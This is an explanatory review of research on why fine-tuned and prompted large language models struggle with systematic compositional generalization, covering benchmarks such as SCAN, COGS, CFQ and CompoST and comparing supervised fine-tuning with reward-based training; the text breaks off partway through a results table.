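# Why fine-tuning and in-context examples often fail to produce systematic compositionality in large language models

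## Composing known parts, and how it is tested

A language is compositional when the meaning of a complex expression depends on the expression's structure and the meanings of its parts. Most contemporary work in semantics takes the principle of compositionality for granted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004). A learner of a compositional language can use what they already know to understand new expressions. For example, someone who knows the commands "jump twice" and "turn left", and has met the word "and" in other commands, should know on first hearing "jump twice and turn left" to jump two times and then turn left.

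Systematic compositionality, or systematicity, is the ability to handle new combinations of known parts under known rules. Productivity is the related ability to handle combinations longer or deeper than any seen in training. For example, a person who has only followed one or two commands at a time shows productivity by following a chain of five.

Large language models produce sentences nobody has written before, so they clearly recombine what they have learned. But when researchers fine-tune them on datasets built to teach composition, or put worked examples in the prompt, the models often do well on combinations that resemble the examples and much worse on other combinations of the same parts.

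### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Doubts about whether neural networks can systematically combine known parts are decades older than language models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized connectionism, the attempt to model the mind with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. They observed that English speakers who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorized a phrase book might manage only one of the two, since each phrase can be learned without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts, like sentences, have parts, and that these two thoughts share theirs. A system that stores parts and rules for combining them can form both thoughts if it can form either. In their view, the networks of the 1980s had no structural relation between the unit for one thought and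 the unit for the other, and learning followed the statistics of experience, so a network could have one thought without the other.

This claim is weaker than "networks cannot be systematic". Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that someone could build a network that represents "the girl loves John" whenever it represents "John loves the girl", but they denied that anything in the architecture enforces the pairing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* also reads them as saying that one can build either systematic or unsystematic networks. Refuting them therefore requires explaining why networks of a given kind are systematic, not just building one that is. Researchers still dispute whether meta-learning, which trains a network on many small artificial grammars, supplies that explanation. Other critics deny that human thought is as systematic as the argument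 needs. Still others, including Paul Smolensky, hold that patterns of activation can have useful internal structure without being strings of symbols.

Whether a trained model generalizes compositionally is an empirical question. Kim and Linzen (2020) point out in *COGS* that this ability is not built into standard networks, so it must come from learning, from architectural biases, or from both. A test for it must distinguish applying a learned rule from recalling similar cases.

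### The compositional split

The usual way to test a trained network is to shuffle the data and hold some of it back. On compositional data this makes for an easy exam, because the held-back items consist mostly of chunks that the network has already seen. A compositional split divides the data more deliberately. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the conditions formally. Let P be a set of parts, R a set of rules for combining them, and C a set of combinations, each consisting of some parts and the rule that joins them. Then:

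- P(test) ⊆ P(train): every part in the test set occurs in training.
- R(test) ⊆ R(train): so does every rule.
- C(train) ∩ C(test) = ∅: no combination occurs in both.

In their example, training contains "jump twice after run", with the answer RUN JUMP JUMP, and "run and turn left", with the answer RUN LTURN. The test asks for "jump twice and turn left", and the right answer is JUMP JUMP LTURN. Every word in the test command appears in training, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain a failure. The test is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs from the training data in a stated way, which here is how the parts are combined. Scoring is usually by exact match, which counts an output as correct only if all of it is correct, so a thirty-action answer with one wrong action scores zero.

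Under this definition, the researcher decides what counts as a part. If "jump twice" is a single part, the test item above joins two familiar parts, but if "jump" and "twice" are separate parts, it nests one combination inside another. Two datasets can therefore both satisfy the definition but differ considerably in difficulty.

### SCAN, COGS and CFQ

Three datasets recur throughout this research. In each, the model must translate English, or something like it, into a formal notation. Computer programs generated all three from explicit rules, so researchers know exactly which parts and rules each item contains.

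| Dataset | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN | jump opposite left and walk thrice | `LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK` |
| COGS | A cat smiled | `cat(x1) AND smile.agent(x2, x1)` |
| CFQ | Was M0 a screenwriter | `select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}` |

SCAN is the simplest of these tests. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built it from 13 words and 6 actions, which yield 20,910 commands. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping, and "jump around left" means turning left and jumping, four times. Their length split trains on commands that need up to 22 actions and tests on those that need 24 to 48, so it measures productivity. Another split measures systematicity almost in isolation. Its training data includes "jump" only by itself, while "run", "walk" and "look" appear in every construction the grammar allows. The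 test set contains all the composed commands with "jump". A parallel split does the same with "turn left".

COGS comes closer to real English. The model must turn a sentence into a logical form, a notation for who did what. In the table, x1 is the thing that word 1 introduces (counting from zero), and x2 is an event of smiling whose agent is x1. Kim and Linzen made a training set of 24,155 examples and tested models on 21 kinds of case that it leaves out. Most of these are lexical. For example, the word "hedgehog" occurs in only one training sentence, as a subject, and the test uses it as an object. The rest are structural, meaning that the shape of the sentence is new. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training, and the test uses them as subjects. Training sentences nest clauses at most two deep, while test sentences nest them three to twelve deep.

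CFQ consists of 239,357 questions, largely about films, with matching queries in SPARQL, a database language. Placeholders such as M0 stand for names, so the model doesn't have to learn them. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), who built CFQ and described it in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, chose the held-out combinations by measuring how far apart training and test were and then optimizing that distance, rather than by hand. They call the parts atoms, which in CFQ are the 443 rules that generate the questions, and the ways those rules fit together compounds. If training contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a test question such as "Who produced Inception?" has familiar atoms and a new compound.

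The divergence between a training set and a test set depends on the frequency p of each atom or compound in training and its frequency q in the test set. It equals 1 minus the sum of p^α × q^(1−α) over all atoms or compounds, so it is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they share nothing. For atoms, α is 0.5, which penalizes any mismatch in frequency. For compounds, α is 0.1, which makes the sum depend mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. For example, a compound that makes up 10% of both the test questions and training adds 0.100 to the sum. If it makes up only 1% of training, it still adds 0.079 with α at 0.1, compared with 0.032 with α at 0.5. It adds zero only if it never occurs in training.

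An algorithm then adds questions to the training and test sets one at a time, choosing each to maximize compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. The resulting splits reach a compound divergence of about 0.70, compared with zero for a random split. Since 0.70 is less than 1, some compounds appear in both sets. CFQ therefore meets the strict disjointness condition only approximately at this level, but it lets researchers adjust the amount of compound divergence.

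The early results, from about 2018 to 2020, came from small networks that researchers trained from scratch on each dataset. On SCAN, the best of Lake and Baroni's 180 recurrent configurations got 99.8% of a random test right, 20.8% of the length split and 1.2% of the composed "jump" commands. The best score on "turn left" was 90.3%, apparently because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands like "walk left", so it had already appeared alongside other actions in training. Even there, one network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left". Adding 32 composed "jump" commands to training raised the "jump" score to 88.4%, which looks more like gradually accumulating evidence than discovering a rule. On CFQ, all three architectures that Keysers and colleagues tried exceeded 95% on a random split and stayed below 20% on the high-divergence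 splits, and accuracy tracked compound divergence much more closely than differences in length. On COGS, Kim and Linzen's models scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences and 16–35% on the held-out cases, with structural cases at or near zero. Fine-tuned language models now do far better on COGS and CFQ, though Fu and Liu's models still scored below 20% on SCAN's length split.

Some of these failures were probably due to the output format rather than an inability to compose. The logical forms in COGS have features that have little to do with meaning, and *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three that strongly affect scores. Deeply nested COGS sentences also require index numbers that never appeared in training outputs. Kim and Linzen checked whether these numbers alone explained the errors on deep nesting and found that only 0.5% of the errors had the right structure with wrong indices, whereas in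 90.3% the model stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced their networks to produce an answer of the correct length, the best score on SCAN's length split rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Much of the apparent failure of productivity was therefore a failure to continue the output, although the networks still did badly on the longest commands even when given the correct length.

Other researchers worried that the tests were too lenient. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization, so a model could improve its score without having learned the rules. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) found that recurrent networks generalized considerably on new splits that recombined familiar words, but not systematically. Convolutional networks, which process neighboring words together, did better on SCAN than recurrent ones, but *Compositionality decomposed*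 (2019) reports that their errors were also unsystematic. The pattern of errors is more informative than the overall score, because a system that has a rule for "around" should be consistently right or consistently wrong across verbs.

### How a language model computes and learns

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from every vector. It compares the query at each position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, gives more weight to the positions that match better, and adds the weighted sum of their values to the current vector. In "jump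 twice", attention can add information about the verb "jump" to the vector at "twice". A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After the top layer, the model multiplies the last vector by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

A representation is the vector of activations with which a model encodes an input at a given layer and position. The similarity between representations can matter a good deal for composition. Lake and Baroni measured it by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. In their recurrent network, "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73. The network had seen "jump" only in isolation, and the similarity between "jump" and its nearest neighbor was at most 0.15. Lake and Baroni suggest that the network failed on "jump twice"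 because it never linked "jump" to the other verbs, so what it had learned about modifying those verbs did not carry over.

In a single forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and each layer normally has its own weights. If layer 20 computes a result, layer 5 cannot use it for the current token.

Language models are first trained to predict the next word in Internet text, and many are then instruction-tuned. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that the first phase has lasting effects on how models behave. In one of its tests, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the answer was a likely sequence of words but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, even though the decoding rule was the same in both cases.

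Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further to reproduce given target outputs token by token. For an input x and a target y, the procedure adjusts the weights to reduce

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the target. While it trains, the model always has the correct earlier tokens in front of it. If each action is one token, "jump twice and turn left" comes down to three predictions: JUMP, then JUMP after JUMP, then LTURN after JUMP JUMP. No term in the sum refers to what "twice" or "and" means. Any setting of the weights that makes those three tokens likely will satisfy it, whether or not the same setting works for "look twice and turn right".

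In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The user writes a prompt containing examples, such as "jump twice" and "turn left" with their answers, followed by the command to translate, and the model uses the examples to perform the task. What it learns from them exists only in its representations of that prompt, so it does not carry over to a new prompt without the examples.

Models also differ in whether they write reasoning steps before the answer, called a chain of thought, or give a direct answer without them. For example, a chain of thought might state that "jump twice" gives JUMP JUMP, that "turn left" gives LTURN, and that "and" puts the first before the second. Writing these steps changes what the network can compute, because each written token goes back into the first layer, so a result from the last layer becomes an input that every layer can use. With a direct answer,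 the model has to do the whole composition in the passes that produce the answer. A score with written steps is therefore little evidence of how a model would do without them.

### Probes, the logit lens and activation patching

Researchers mostly use three tools to find where composition breaks down inside a network, because test scores alone cannot show this. Each tool supports a different kind of conclusion.

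A probe is a small model that researchers train to extract a given piece of information from another model's representations. They record the vectors at one layer and position for many inputs and label each with the fact of interest, for instance which verb "twice" applies to. Then they fit a classifier, usually a linear one, and test it on new inputs. High accuracy means that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A flexible probe may also compute the answer from simpler features, so careful researchers run a control, such as a second probe trained on scrambled labels.

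The logit lens requires no training. Normally, only the top layer's vector goes through the matrix that produces token scores. A researcher using the logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer's vector and looks at which tokens score highest, as if the model had stopped there. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the lower layers might yield nothing sensible, while a layer past the middle might rank "Paris" first. This shows roughly when an answer forms. But lower layers may well hold information in a form that the output matrix cannot decode, so the absence of a word is weak evidence that the model has not computed it.

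Activation patching changes a model's internal activations to see how the output changes. The researcher runs the model on "jump twice" and saves the vector at one layer and position, then runs it on "walk twice" and swaps in the saved vector at the same place. If the output changes from WALK WALK to JUMP JUMP, that vector carried the identity of the verb and the later layers used it. Repeating the swap at every layer and position maps where the information is and when the model uses it. Unlike the other two tools, patching provides causal evidence, but only for the pair of inputs tested. If a swap changes nothing, another part of the network may carry the same information.

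## How fine-tuned models perform on unseen combinations

The early tests used networks trained only on the task's dataset. Language models are pretrained on a great deal of English, and usually a lot of code, before fine-tuning. Two recent studies tested whether a pretrained model that is fine-tuned on all the parts of a task and some of their combinations can handle the other combinations.

### Database questions in CompoST

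*CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) uses DBpedia, a public database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. As in CFQ, the model must turn an English question into a SPARQL query, but it must also use DBpedia's real names for people and relations so that the query runs.

Schmidt and colleagues call a model systematic if, whenever it can write correct queries for some questions, it can also do so for every other question built from the same constituents and rules. Suppose training contains "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?" and "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" The first question shows how to join two conditions with "and", and the second shows how to chain two relations. A systematic model should also be able to write a correct query to find someone who is both the spouse of Robinson's child and a parent of Malia Obama.

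Each question corresponds to a small graph in which every edge is a fact. The full graphs have two or three branches, each two or three facts long, so the largest has nine edges. Schmidt and colleagues generated a question for each full graph and for every connected piece of it, then put the small pieces in training and held back the large ones. Training includes pieces with up to 75% of the full graph's edges (six of nine) in the easy set, 50% in the medium set, and 25% in the hard set. The limit is never below two edges, so training always shows both chaining and "and". Each set has 2,803 pairs of questions and queries, and the larger half of the held-back questions serves as the test. Schmidt and colleagues meant to test systematicity alone, but because the test questions are bigger than the training questions as well as new, a low score could also reflect a lack of productivity.

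The main score, F1, compares the results of the model's query with those of the reference query. It combines precision, the share of returned results that are right, with recall, the share of right results that were returned. A perfect average over all questions is 1. A query worded differently from the reference gets full credit if it returns the same results.

A separate compositionality score applies the F1 formula, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), to different counts:

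- TP (true positives): the model answers a question correctly, along with every smaller question contained in it.
- FP (false positives): the model answers a question correctly but gets at least one of the smaller questions wrong.
- FN (false negatives): the model gets a question wrong despite correctly answering smaller questions that together cover all its edges.

A model loses points if it answers a combined question correctly but gets the parts wrong, or the reverse. A wrong answer to the combined question does not count if the model also gets the parts wrong.

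Schmidt and colleagues ran over 400 experiments with five models, using zero-shot prompts (instructions without examples), few-shot prompts (instructions with solved examples) or fine-tuning. In a "self-contained" version of the task, the input also includes up to ten smaller questions with their queries, which together contain everything needed for the answer. The table shows the test scores of the best configuration in each category, with F1 first and compositionality second.

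| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.16 | 0.04 / 0.06 |
| Few-shot | 0.09 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.08 / 0.07 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.45 / 0.31 | 0.26 / 0.22 | 0.09 / 0.10 |
| Few-shot, self-contained | 0.57 / 0.52 | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.51 / 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned, self-contained | 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.30 / 0.41 |

The fine-tuned model is always GPT-4o-mini, and it answers directly. The best prompted model is usually Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Most of the best prompts for the ordinary task used chain of thought, but none of those for the self-contained task did.

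On the ordinary task, fine-tuning beat prompting, but its advantage shrank from 0.36 on the easy set to 0.01 on the hard one. The fine-tuned model had learned its training data, scoring between 0.92 and 0.95 on it. After training on the hard set, it could handle three branches despite having seen at most two, but its score fell to 0.01 when each of the three branches had three facts. On one large graph from the medium set, it did fairly well on questions with up to two more facts than those in training, but got nearly all larger questions wrong.

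The low few-shot scores are weaker evidence about composition. The best few-shot configuration for the hard set scored only 0.51 even on questions about a single fact. DBpedia's names for relations are idiosyncratic, and a model that doesn't know them can't combine them.

The self-contained task mostly removes this problem, and there fine-tuning did worse than few-shot prompting on the easy and hard sets but better on the medium one. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model may have overfitted the training examples. Its scores on the hard set, 0.99 in training and 0.30 on the test, are consistent with this. But the comparison is between a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and a prompted Llama 3.3, so part of the difference may come from the models themselves. The two models' compositionality scores are also nearly equal on the easy and hard sets, so the fine-tuned model wasn't clearly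 worse at combining the parts it did know.

### Passives, questions and other sentence transformations

In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of database names by having models rewrite English sentences. Passivization turns "The baker took the muffin away" into "The muffin was taken away by the baker". Question formation then moves "was" to the front, giving "Was the muffin taken away by the baker?"

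The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote Chen and colleagues' dataset from instructions and examples. The dataset has 19,100 examples of ten single transformations and 3,881 examples of eight double ones. Letters stand for the transformations, so "Transform (A)" before a sentence calls for one transformation and a label such as "A+B" calls for two. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on pairs such as A after B and B after C, so its training included both A and C, but never together. They then tested it on A after C.

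Most of the results come from fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices, here equal to 0.52% of the parameters. Besides exact match, Chen and colleagues report partial match, which accepts an output if at least 80% of the distinct words that appear in either the output or the target appear in both. The scores below are for the model that saw the intermediate sentences during training.

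| Test | Exact match | Partial match |
|---|---|---|
| Single transformations | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| Familiar pairs | 0.0% | 87.0% |
| Familiar pairs, intermediate sentence given | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| New pairs | 0.0% | 45.8% |
| New pairs, intermediate sentence given | 4.9% | 9.9% |

Without the intermediate sentence, the model scores zero on exact match even for pairs it trained on, so its failure on new pairs could reflect trouble with double transformations in general. With the intermediate sentence, exact match falls from 82.7% on familiar pairs to 4.9% on new ones, even though the model only has to form a question once it has "The muffin was taken away by the baker", and it gets 96.4% of single transformations right. It may have learned "A+B" as the name of one long transformation rather than as an instruction to apply two. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the model can, to some extent,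 treat double transformations as extended single ones.

A second model, trained without intermediate sentences, did slightly better on new pairs when given those sentences at test time, with 8.5% exact matches. It also scored zero without them.

The partial match scores probably don't show that the models half-succeeded, because partial match ignores word order. If it also ignores capitals and punctuation, the passive sentence about the muffin and the question made from it count as identical, so a model that only passivized the sentence would get full credit. Giving the intermediate sentence lowered partial match on new pairs from 45.8% to 9.9%, so it's hard to say that it helped much.

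The dataset is also small. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all of the model's weights, exact match was only 54.8% on single transformations and 37.2% on familiar pairs. They attributed this to too little data and did not test new pairs with that method. The LoRA model clearly learned the single transformations, but it was trained on only about 500 examples of each double transformation. Ten transformations can form 90 ordered pairs (many of them ungrammatical), and the dataset covers eight. So few pairs give little evidence that "+" works the same way for every pair of letters. The LoRA model failed on new pairs with this training set, but training on a wider variety of pairs might change that result.

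Chen and colleagues also looked for the transformations inside a smaller model, Pythia-410M. They averaged the last layer's vectors over each sentence and subtracted the average for the original sentence from the average for the transformed one. The differences clustered by transformation, with related transformations close together. This is weak evidence that the model that failed has the parts and only fails to combine them, because the clusters come from a different model. Passives and questions also differ in obvious words such as "was" and "by", and a model could represent those differences without having any operation that it can apply to a new sentence.

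### Words and combinations seen in pretraining

A compositional split controls only the fine-tuning data, so the model may have seen the held-out combinations during pretraining. *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) compares this to a flawed version of the "wug" test. In the original 1958 test, children heard the made-up word "wug" and had to give its plural. A child who answered "wugs" had to be applying a rule, but with a real word like "slug", the child could have remembered hearing "slugs". COGS has the same flaw for pretrained models. Its training set contains "hedgehog" only as a subject, but Internet text contains many sentences with "hedgehog" as an object.

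To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues replaced the 21 controlled words in COGS and fine-tuned T5-base, a pretrained model that had scored about 83% on the original held-out cases. The model scored 64–69% when the replacements were made-up words such as "bahufowu", and 6–32% when they were new tokens whose embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) had not been used in pretraining.

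Hidden memorization may not explain the whole difference. Kim and colleagues also tested the replacement words in roles where the model had already seen them. With made-up words, the model scored 70–78% in these familiar roles and 74–80% in new ones, so the drop seems to come from handling strange words rather than from putting them in new places. With new embeddings, it scored 38–79% in familiar roles but only 7–37% in new ones, which does look like a failure to compose. But in that condition, a smaller T5 scored 75% without any pretraining and 28% with full pretraining. Pretraining seems to make it harder for a model to use vectors unlike the ones it knows, so this control may underestimate what the model can do with ordinary words.

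*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the experiment to more datasets and again found that pretrained models did worse on words that were new to them. Replacing the words didn't bring the tests into agreement. Agreement among the altered tests fell from 0.49 to 0.41, while their average agreement with the unaltered tests barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.26. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, by Peng, Uselis and colleagues, found a similar pattern outside language. The accuracy of CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions, fell steadily on synthetic data as the test combinations went from seen to unseen.

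Exposure is a poor explanation for the failures in CompoST and the transformation study, because it should raise scores, and the scores in both were low. LLaMA3-8B's training data surely included thousands of passive questions, but the model couldn't connect what it had learned from them to a new pair of letters.

The choice of task can also make a model seem better at composition than it is. SCAN commands name the actions to perform, so the model never has to work out which ones it needs. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained small transformers from scratch to turn one grid of digits into another through actions such as shifting rows and rotating blocks. Their largest model solved 79.6% of an ordinary held-out test but 55.3% of a test designed to include actions that cancel or hide one another's effects. When they limited those interactions,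 or supplied every action but the last, the success rate returned to roughly the ordinary level. However, finding the actions that turn one grid into another is partly a search problem, so the lower score doesn't measure composition alone.

### Whether the training data determines the answer

A test can also be unfair to the model if the training examples don't determine the right answer. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019), by Geiger and colleagues, treats a learning problem as a tree of functions, each of which takes the results of the functions below it as input. A split between training and test data is fair if a simple baseline learner can learn the task perfectly from the training data. That learner is essentially a lookup table that records what each function does to each kind of argument. If training never shows a function with some kind of argument,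 the table has a gap that the learner has no basis for filling.

By this standard, the COGS test of phrases like "the cake on the plate" as subjects is unfair, because they appear only as objects in training. *ReCOGS* points out that a learner could reasonably conclude that such phrases never occur as subjects, since real languages treat subjects and objects differently. The transformation study raises a similar doubt. If training never applies A to the output of C, testing that combination is fair only if the output of C counts as the same kind of sentence as those A is applied to in training. An English speaker would say that it obviously does for passives and questions, but the fine-tuning data doesn't establish this.

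Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, agree that a full table would be sufficient for fairness but deny that it is necessary. People routinely understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have never encountered, so a test of human-like generalization can require the same of a model. This seems to me a good reason to keep such tests, but a less convincing reason to blame a network that has seen only COGS, because people have had a lifetime of other sentences to learn from.

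### Output formats and exact match

Arbitrary features of the answer format can also lower scores. COGS writes each variable as an "x", an underscore and a number. In *ReCOGS*, Wu and colleagues deleted the "x" and the underscore, which carry no meaning, and trained small transformers from scratch. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 81.1% on sentences whose object is a name that appeared only in isolation during training. In the original training data, a comma precedes "x" 44,846 times but precedes "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times, so the models had probably learned to write "x" after a comma almost regardless of the sentence. The models also handled deeply nested sentences much better when they were trained on existing examples joined end to end, which exposed them to long outputs and high variable numbers without adding deeper nesting.

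They also attributed the failure on subjects like "the cake on the plate" mostly to variable numbers, which follow word positions and are therefore low for subjects. Moving objects to the front of some sentences and inserting "um" throughout others raised accuracy from 0% to 20.5%. Adding phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship" to both subjects and objects raised it to 24.7%. Moisio and colleagues repeated the second experiment and got 32.0%, with large differences between runs. When they kept the new phrases only in subjects, accuracy fell to 0.2%. Low variable numbers still occurred with these phrases, so numbering can't explain the gain. Moisio and colleagues argue that training on several kinds of noun phrase in both positions helps a network treat them as interchangeable.

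Exact match also penalizes differences that don't affect meaning. Wu and colleagues replaced it with a score that ignores the order of the statements and accepts any consistent renaming of the variables. For example, "table(46) AND sturdy(46)" counts as equivalent to "table(1) AND sturdy(1)", but "table(46) AND sturdy(7)" does not, because it describes two things instead of one. CompoST mostly avoids this problem by comparing query results. In the transformation study, however, the target for "It seems that the chef placed the ingredients on the counter" uses "seems to place", so a model that wrote the more accurate "seems to have placed" would get no credit under exact match.

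Models still fail on some unseen combinations when the output format is improved. *ReCOGS* numbers variables at random in its revised dataset, and models scored lower on it than on a version that kept the original numbering, so the old format had made the task easier in some ways as well as harder in others. On grammatical subjects like "the cake on the plate", the transformers averaged 4.5% even under the more lenient scoring.

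## Imitating target outputs compared with rewarding whole answers

Some of these failures may come from how fine-tuning scores a model. Fu and Liu argue that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to predict each next token, whereas whether a composition is correct depends on the whole output. An answer can look plausible at every step and still break the rule the input calls for. They compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

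### What the two methods optimize

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the target tokens, each conditioned on the input and the correct tokens before it. In SCAN, the answer to "jump around left" is LTURN JUMP repeated four times. Given the first LTURN JUMP, the model can predict the other six actions by alternating, and it needs the word "around" only to determine when to stop. The loss can therefore fall a long way before the model has learned what "around" means. Training also reinforces fragments common to many answers every time they appear.

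Scoring tokens and scoring whole answers are more closely related than they sound, though. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so L is the negative log probability of the whole target, and a model that brought it to zero would write every training answer perfectly. But a model with a low loss can still get most answers wrong. Suppose a model gives 29 of an answer's 30 actions a probability of 0.99 each and the other 0.2. Its average loss is only about 0.06 per token, but it would get the full answer right about 15% of the time. The loss also never includes the wrong answers that the model itself writes.

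Reinforcement learning instead maximizes the expected reward of answers that the model itself samples. Fu and Liu used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of K answers to the same input and compares them with one another. If answer i earns reward rᵢ, and the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ.

Suppose a model samples eight answers to "jump twice and turn left", and each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each incorrect answer earns 0. If two answers are correct, the mean reward μ is 0.25 and the standard deviation σ is 0.433.

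| Sampled answer | Copies | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUMP JUMP LTURN | 2 | 1 | +1.73 |
| JUMP LTURN | 4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| JUMP JUMP RTURN | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the correct JUMPs in JUMP JUMP RTURN are penalized along with the wrong turn. Comparing answers within the group partly corrects this. All eight answers start with JUMP, so the advantages for that choice add up to zero. The advantages for following it with a second JUMP add up to +2.31, and those for following it with LTURN add up to −2.31. If all eight answers are wrong, or all are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

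The full objective, which training maximizes, is

J = E[(1/K) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Aᵢ)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and ρᵢₜ is the current probability of token t in that answer divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Clipping this ratio limits how far one batch can move the model. The last term penalizes the trained model π for drifting from a reference model π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

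### Fu and Liu's comparison

Fu and Liu trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on SCAN, COGS, CFQ and GeoQuery, which is a small set of questions about US geography with matching database queries. GRPO was unstable when started from the original models, so they fine-tuned the models first. They then sampled eight answers per input and tried two rewards. The binary reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The composite reward adds a parts score to a structure score. The parts score is the share of the correct answer's parts that appear anywhere in the output. For the structure score, they replace each distinct part with a placeholder and count matching positions, so WALK WALK RTURN gets full marks for structure when the correct answer is JUMP JUMP LTURN.

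The table shows exact-match percentages, averaged over three runs. The CFQ column averages three high-divergence splits.

| Model and training | SCAN length | SCAN turn left | COGS | GeoQuery template | GeoQuery length | CFQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned | 11.9 | 69.0 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 43.2 | 81.1 |
| Llama, binary reward | 18.5 | 71.5 | 83.9 | 52.5 | 45.9 | 83.1 |
| Llama, composite reward | 23.4 | 70.7 | 82.9 | 52.1 | 46.2 | 83.9 |
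| Qwen, fine-tuned | 18.4 | 78.1 | 82.1 | 73.7 | 28.2 | 78.7 |
| Qwen, binary reward | 22.7 | 79.1 | 83.2 | 75.3 | 32.1 | 80.5 |
| Qwen, composite reward | 21.8 | 78.8 | 83.2 | 77.9 | 33.8 | 80.8 |

Reward training helped in every column, but usually by only one to five points. GeoQuery's template test has 276 questions, so Llama's gain there with the binary reward amounts to about six more correct answers. The largest gains were on SCAN's length split, where scores were still the lowest.

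Scores differ much more between columns than between training methods. Llama scored 12% on SCAN's length split and 81% on COGS after fine-tuning with the same loss, so imitating tokens can't be the whole explanation for failure. Most of the COGS test puts familiar words in new roles, which pretraining may make easier, while the length split requires longer outputs than any in training. But pretraining did little for SCAN. The best of Lake and Baroni's small recurrent networks had beaten both fine-tuned models on the length and "turn left" splits, although Fu and Liu report averages rather than best scores.

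### Copied fragments and nearly correct answers

If fine-tuned models favor familiar fragments, their wrong answers should contain more of them. Fu and Liu tested this with trigrams, sequences of three consecutive output tokens. From each model's wrong answers, they discarded any trigram that also occurred in the correct answer, then checked how common the rest were in the training outputs. On both CFQ and GeoQuery, the remaining trigrams from the fine-tuned models were more common in the training outputs than those from the reward-trained models.

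This fits *ReCOGS*'s finding that small networks tend to write "x" after a comma, but it is still fairly indirect evidence. Models trained with the two methods got different questions wrong, and the reward-trained models' remaining errors may come from harder questions that are less likely to elicit common fragments. Fu and Liu also didn't run the analysis on SCAN, where fine-tuning did worst. The composite reward reduced copying further than the binary reward without consistently raising accuracy, so copying may be more a result of failed composition than its cause.

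Most wrong answers on SCAN's length split are close to right. Llama trained with the composite reward averaged 98.0% on the parts score and 92.4% on the structure score there, but only 23.4% on exact match. On the hardest CFQ split, it averaged 98.7%, 90.5% and 83.4%. A high parts score is easy to get on SCAN because there are only six actions and an answer gets full credit for including each required action once. The structure score is more informative. An answer that should have 26 actions but stops after the first 24 scores 92% on structure and zero on exact match. The model had already been trained with the reward, so scoring whole answers did not eliminate these near misses.

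### Better ranking of answers already within reach

A model that gains a new ability should solve problems that it previously could not solve even with many attempts. To check this, Fu and Liu sampled up to ten answers per question and measured pass@k, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among k samples. These are the scores for Llama.

| Training | SCAN length, 1 attempt | SCAN length, 10 attempts | Hardest CFQ split, 1 attempt | Hardest CFQ split, 10 attempts |
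|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 11.0 | 23.8 | 77.9 | 83.3 |
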